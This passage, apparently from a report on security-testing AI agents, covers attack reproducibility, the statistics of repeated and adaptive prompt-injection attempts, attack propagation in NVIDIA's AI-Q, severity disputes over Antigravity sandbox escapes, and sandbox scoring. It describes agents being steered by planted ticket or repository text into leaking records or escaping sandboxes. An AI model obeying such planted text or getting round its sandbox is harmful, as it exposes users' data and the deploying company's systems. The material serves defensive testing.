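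A language model calculates how likely each token is to come next, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. One different token early on can lead the model to call a different tool, and that tool's output influences every later step. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, the same input can produce different output, partly because the provider's machines may group their calculations differently depending on how busy they are.

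Other differences between attempts are easy to miss. The agent may have saved a note during the first attempt, or a search may return different pages. The provider may also have updated the model without changing its name. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that failures in agents often come from interactions between components, which makes them hard to reproduce or trace.

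A vendor that tries an attack once may therefore reject a valid report, as nearly happened with the Git attack on Codex. Testers can prevent this by giving the vendor or client enough detail to recreate the conditions and stating how often the attack worked.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | The provider may change the model behind a general name |
| Harness version, system prompt and settings | Some attacks work only in one approval mode |
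| Tools, their descriptions and the permissions of each account | A missing permission can make a dangerous agent look safe |
| Exact attack text, and the starting state of files and memory | A corrected spelling mistake can stop an attack |
| The definition of success, and who or what applied it | A person and a judge model may disagree |
| Every attempt, including failures | Three successes in four attempts differ greatly from three in 400 |
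| Full tool logs | They show which component stopped a failed attack |

Under a February 2025 version of Google's general rules for rewarding outside researchers, a good report includes version numbers, a demonstration, steps that reliably reproduce the problem and a short analysis of its impact. Google pays 1.5 times as much if the researcher also explains the root cause and proposes a fix. With an agent, researchers may be unable to supply steps that work every time. The equivalent is a success count, such as 3 successes in 40 attempts from the same starting state.

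The count is only as reliable as the scoring. Ghosh and colleagues used a judge model for many of their tests and compared 99 of its scores with human scores. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the judge gave the same score as a person in 76.8% of cases and was within half a point in 98%. On average, it scored attacks slightly lower than people did. Using a planted code avoids most of this uncertainty, because ordinary software can check whether the code appears in a reply.

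### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a planted ticket steers the invented company's agent 2% of the time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so testers have about a 64% chance of finding the weakness in 50 attempts. They need 149 attempts for a 95% chance.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of finding it in 10 attempts | Chance in 50 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
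|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 598 |

Testers have to estimate an attack's success rate from the results. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. No success in 50 attempts therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.8%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this bound. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

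One success in 50 attempts also leaves the true success rate very uncertain. The estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%.

Even a success rate well below the 5.8% upper bound can be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. An attack that works 0.5% of the time would probably have failed in all 50 of the testers' attempts, but a stranger who can file 20 tickets a day has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 30 days.

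Testers also learn less from repeating one attack than from trying different ones. Ghosh and colleagues ran 21 attacks five times each in each of 22 attack scenarios, which made 105 runs per scenario. No attack succeeded in three of the scenarios. If all 105 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate in each of those three would be about 2.8%. If the five repeats of an attack always had the same result, there would be only 21 separate results and the bound would be about 13%. The right figure is probably in between.

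Testers learn little from repeating the same request to a deterministic control, which normally gives the same answer every time. They learn more by varying the request, for example by using a different tool or account. A clean result shows that the control blocked the requests they tried, and the main uncertainty is whether they missed one that would get through.

### Attackers who adapt

The 5.8% bound applies to further attempts like the first 50. An attacker can study those failures and try something else, so the real chance of a successful attack may be much higher.

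In the GPT-5.5 results from Chen and colleagues' study of browser agents, the original attack success rate was 0.49%. At that rate, 64 independent attempts per task would succeed at least once on about 27% of tasks. With revision after each failure, attacks succeeded on 65.23% of tasks. The comparison probably understates the effect of revision, because some tasks are harder to attack than others and simple repetition would do little on the hardest ones.

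A public competition showed the same danger on a much larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing data or taking a forbidden financial action. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. When the researchers tested 19 models on a benchmark built from strong attacks, nearly all the models broke their rules for most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

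Attacks adapted to a specific defence can also show that its original tests were too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original studies had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, using both automated searches and human testers, and got success rates above 90% against most of the 12. A company buying such a defence should ask whether anyone has tested it with attacks designed to defeat it.

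These studies may exaggerate what a stranger could do to the invented company's agent. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model that revised the attacks could use information about what the agent had done, but someone who files a ticket may see only the reply. The company might also notice hundreds of odd tickets and close the account. But an attacker could practise privately on a copy of the company's open-source harness, then file only the ticket that worked best.

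Testers should therefore run a fixed set of attacks that the client can repeat later, then spend the rest of the time revising attacks that fail. The final report should say how many attempts they made, how long they spent and what feedback they had. The client can evaluate a claim like "no success in 50 fixed attempts and three days of revised attacks", but not one like "resistant to prompt injection".

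### How far an attack travels

A test that checks only the final result can miss an attack that almost worked. A framework published in November 2025 by Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera measures how an attack changes as it moves through a workflow. It uses the probe method described earlier.

The researchers tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. Some attacks were in the user's request and others were in the search results. The researchers measured the effect at three steps in each of 2,310 runs, which produced 6,930 scores between 0 and 1.

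| Source of the attack | Mean score after the first summary | Mean score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in search results lost more than half their effect by the final report, while attacks from the user lost none. One likely reason is that later steps still work towards the user's request, so they tend to remove unrelated text but keep a harmful request. The paper says the two later steps reduced the risk from search results by 68% and 65%, but the means in the table fit only if those figures are the share of risk that each step left.

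The company can use such measurements to decide where to add a control and to tell whether an attack failed because a component resisted it or because the hostile text never reached it. Some attacks scored half a point for partial success, so a mean score isn't the probability of a successful attack. Averages can also hide a serious weakness, because some scenarios with very low averages still had at least one successful attack.

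The researchers then added a rule to the system prompt of the last step, telling the model not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. They retested four scenarios where the assistant had been consistently vulnerable. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded fully in every scenario. They did not measure whether the rule made the reports less useful.

The results may not apply to many other agents, because AI-Q follows a fixed sequence and doesn't choose its own tools, and most of the attacks tried to change the text of a report. If the invented company's agent obeys a ticket and sends a customer's record in its first turn, later steps can't undo the damage. Testers of such an agent should measure an attack's effect at each tool call as well as in the final reply.

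### How severe is a finding?

Testers rate findings by severity so the client knows what to fix first. The rating usually combines the damage an attack could do with how hard the attack is to carry out. Public records of software flaws often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them out of 10. Under version 3.1, a typical flaw that gives a remote attacker full control of a program scores 9.8 if no user has to do anything, 8.8 if a user has to act, and 7.5 if the attack also depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

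These distinctions are hard to apply to agents. If an agent opens a hostile file while doing its job, it isn't obvious whether that counts as a user acting. Ghosh and colleagues consider CVSS suitable for rating security flaws in an AI product but insufficient for judging harm to users, because a small fault in one component can cause serious harm later in the workflow.

#### The Antigravity dispute

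Google's response to two reports from Pillar shows how much a severity rating depends on the assumed attacker. According to Cohen and colleagues, Google downgraded both Antigravity sandbox escapes because it considered them difficult to exploit. For the first, Google explained that an attacker would have to deceive the user or rely on the user trusting a repository that contained planted instructions. It gave no such detail for the second.

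Pillar replied, as paraphrased by The Next Web, that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents create. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about agents in general. Agents routinely read documentation, bug reports, code comments and web pages that strangers may have written, so an attacker may not need to persuade the user to do anything unusual.

In Google's 2025 reward rules, a downgrade reduces the researcher's payment by a fixed step, for example from $5,000 to $3,133.70. Possible reasons include minor impact, the need for significant action by the victim, and an attack that Google considers possible but unexploitable in practice. Google's panel will reconsider a payment if the researcher supplies a new attack scenario. The rules predate Antigravity, so Google may have applied different ones to these reports. A payment decision and a client's repair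 list have different purposes, so a client shouldn't postpone a repair just because a vendor reduced a reward.

The case for a lower rating is stronger for the first report. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) acknowledges that the attack required the user to have turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default. The second attack bypassed Secure Mode. Pillar has not published a success rate for planted instructions in either case, so Google may be right that the attacks would often fail.

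Google doesn't treat every attack of this kind as minor. CyberScoop describes an earlier Antigravity flaw that also involved prompt injection and a bypass of Secure Mode. Pillar reported it on 6 January, and Google fixed it by 28 February and paid a reward.

Specifying who the attacker is in each rating resolves much of the disagreement. The ratings below are one reasonable way to judge a flaw that lets a file written by an agent run code outside the sandbox.

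| Assumed attacker | What still has to happen | Reasonable rating |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can already run programs as the user | Nothing | Low, because the attacker gains little |
| A stranger who must persuade a developer to open a hostile repository | The developer agrees, and the model obeys the planted text | Medium or high |
| A stranger who can add text to something the agent already reads | The model obeys | High |
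| Someone who has already steered the agent | Nothing | High, or critical if the machine holds important credentials |

Google's explanation fits the second row, and Pillar's general argument fits the third. The last row is the fairest for assessing the sandbox itself, because a sandbox is supposed to limit the damage after an agent has gone wrong. A company deciding how urgently to fix the flaw on its own machines also needs to consider what its agents read. If it uses Antigravity only on its own reviewed code, it can reasonably give the flaw a lower priority than a company whose agent opens strangers' contributions every day.

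Testers should list the damage, the assumed attacker and the measured success rate separately, then give an overall rating. If they report only one combined number, the client can't adjust it when circumstances change. A 2% success rate should not turn a critical finding into a minor one if the attacker can easily retry. Clear ratings matter because, according to Cobalt's figures, most high-risk AI findings go unfixed.

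### Can a sandbox have a score?

The seven-layer sandbox taxonomy rates the environment instead of individual attacks. Coder's chief executive promoted it in the TechRadar opinion piece. Coder sells development environments, including ones for AI agents, so it could benefit if customers start comparing sandboxes this way.

The layers are separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logs. Each layer gets the strength score from 0 to 4 described earlier and a granularity score from 0 to 3. The strength scores together form a "fingerprint" that buyers can compare across products. The scheme includes scores for 26 products and a program for checking the claims against a running sandbox.

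The taxonomy also includes rules for particular threats. A sandbox counts as addressing data theft only if its protections for files, network and credentials each score at least 2. The invented company's container would fail if its network limit scored only 1, however well it protected files. Requiring a minimum score for each layer is more useful than taking an average, which would hide the weak layer.

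Nearly all the scores so far come from product documentation rather than tests. Several flaws described in this report were cases where a product did not behave as documented. A sandbox could get a high score for blocking network connections and still let data out through DNS lookups.

The Coder chief executive identifies two more gaps. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing its credentials. The log score measures whether logs exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how quickly a person learns that something is wrong.

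The advice to combine products by taking the highest score for each layer is also too optimistic, because one product's protection may not cover everything another product runs. In Cursor, for example, a strict limit on the agent's processes did not apply to the Python extension that ran the agent's file. The combined score should reflect the least protected route an attacker could use, and finding that route requires a test.

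The seven layers still make a good checklist. Testers can record a score for each, mark whether it comes from a test or from documentation, and list any programs the protection doesn't cover. They shouldn't add the scores together or treat a high fingerprint as a clean test result.

### When to test again

Ghosh and colleagues warn that changes to an agent's model, tools or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it ends. Repeating the whole test after every change would be expensive, so the company should repeat only the parts the change could affect.

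| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, system prompt or model settings | Planted-text tests, including new variations, and tests of any judge that changed |
| New harness version or changed approval rules | Scripted tests of file limits, commands and approvals |
| New tool, MCP server or tool description | The search for paths from untrusted text to harm, then tests of the new paths |
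| New permission, role or token | Direct tests with the agent's credentials, and the permission graph |
| New source of text or group of users | Access tests, planted-text tests and the severity of earlier findings |
| New sandbox, host kernel, editor or extension | Marker tests for escapes and network egress |

A new permission can change the severity of an old finding. If the invented company gives its agent access to a second bucket, an old ticket attack may become much more serious even though its success rate stays the same. The company should also treat removing any approval prompt as a permission change, because the agent can then do more without a person's approval.

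Some changes come from outside the company, such as when a provider updates a model or the owner of a remote MCP server changes what a tool does without announcing it. The company can use fixed versions where possible and run a small set of automated tests on a schedule. The probe method can limit the resources these tests need.

Retests after a repair need enough attempts to show a difference. If an attack originally succeeded 2% of the time, ten attempts would all fail about 82% of the time even if nothing had changed. To confirm a lower rate, the testers would need 149 attempts without a success, as well as variations in case the repair blocks only the original wording. If the company has instead removed the agent's access to the data, the testers can check the repair directly by requesting the forbidden record through every route they know. They can then request a permitted record to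 check that the agent can still do its job.
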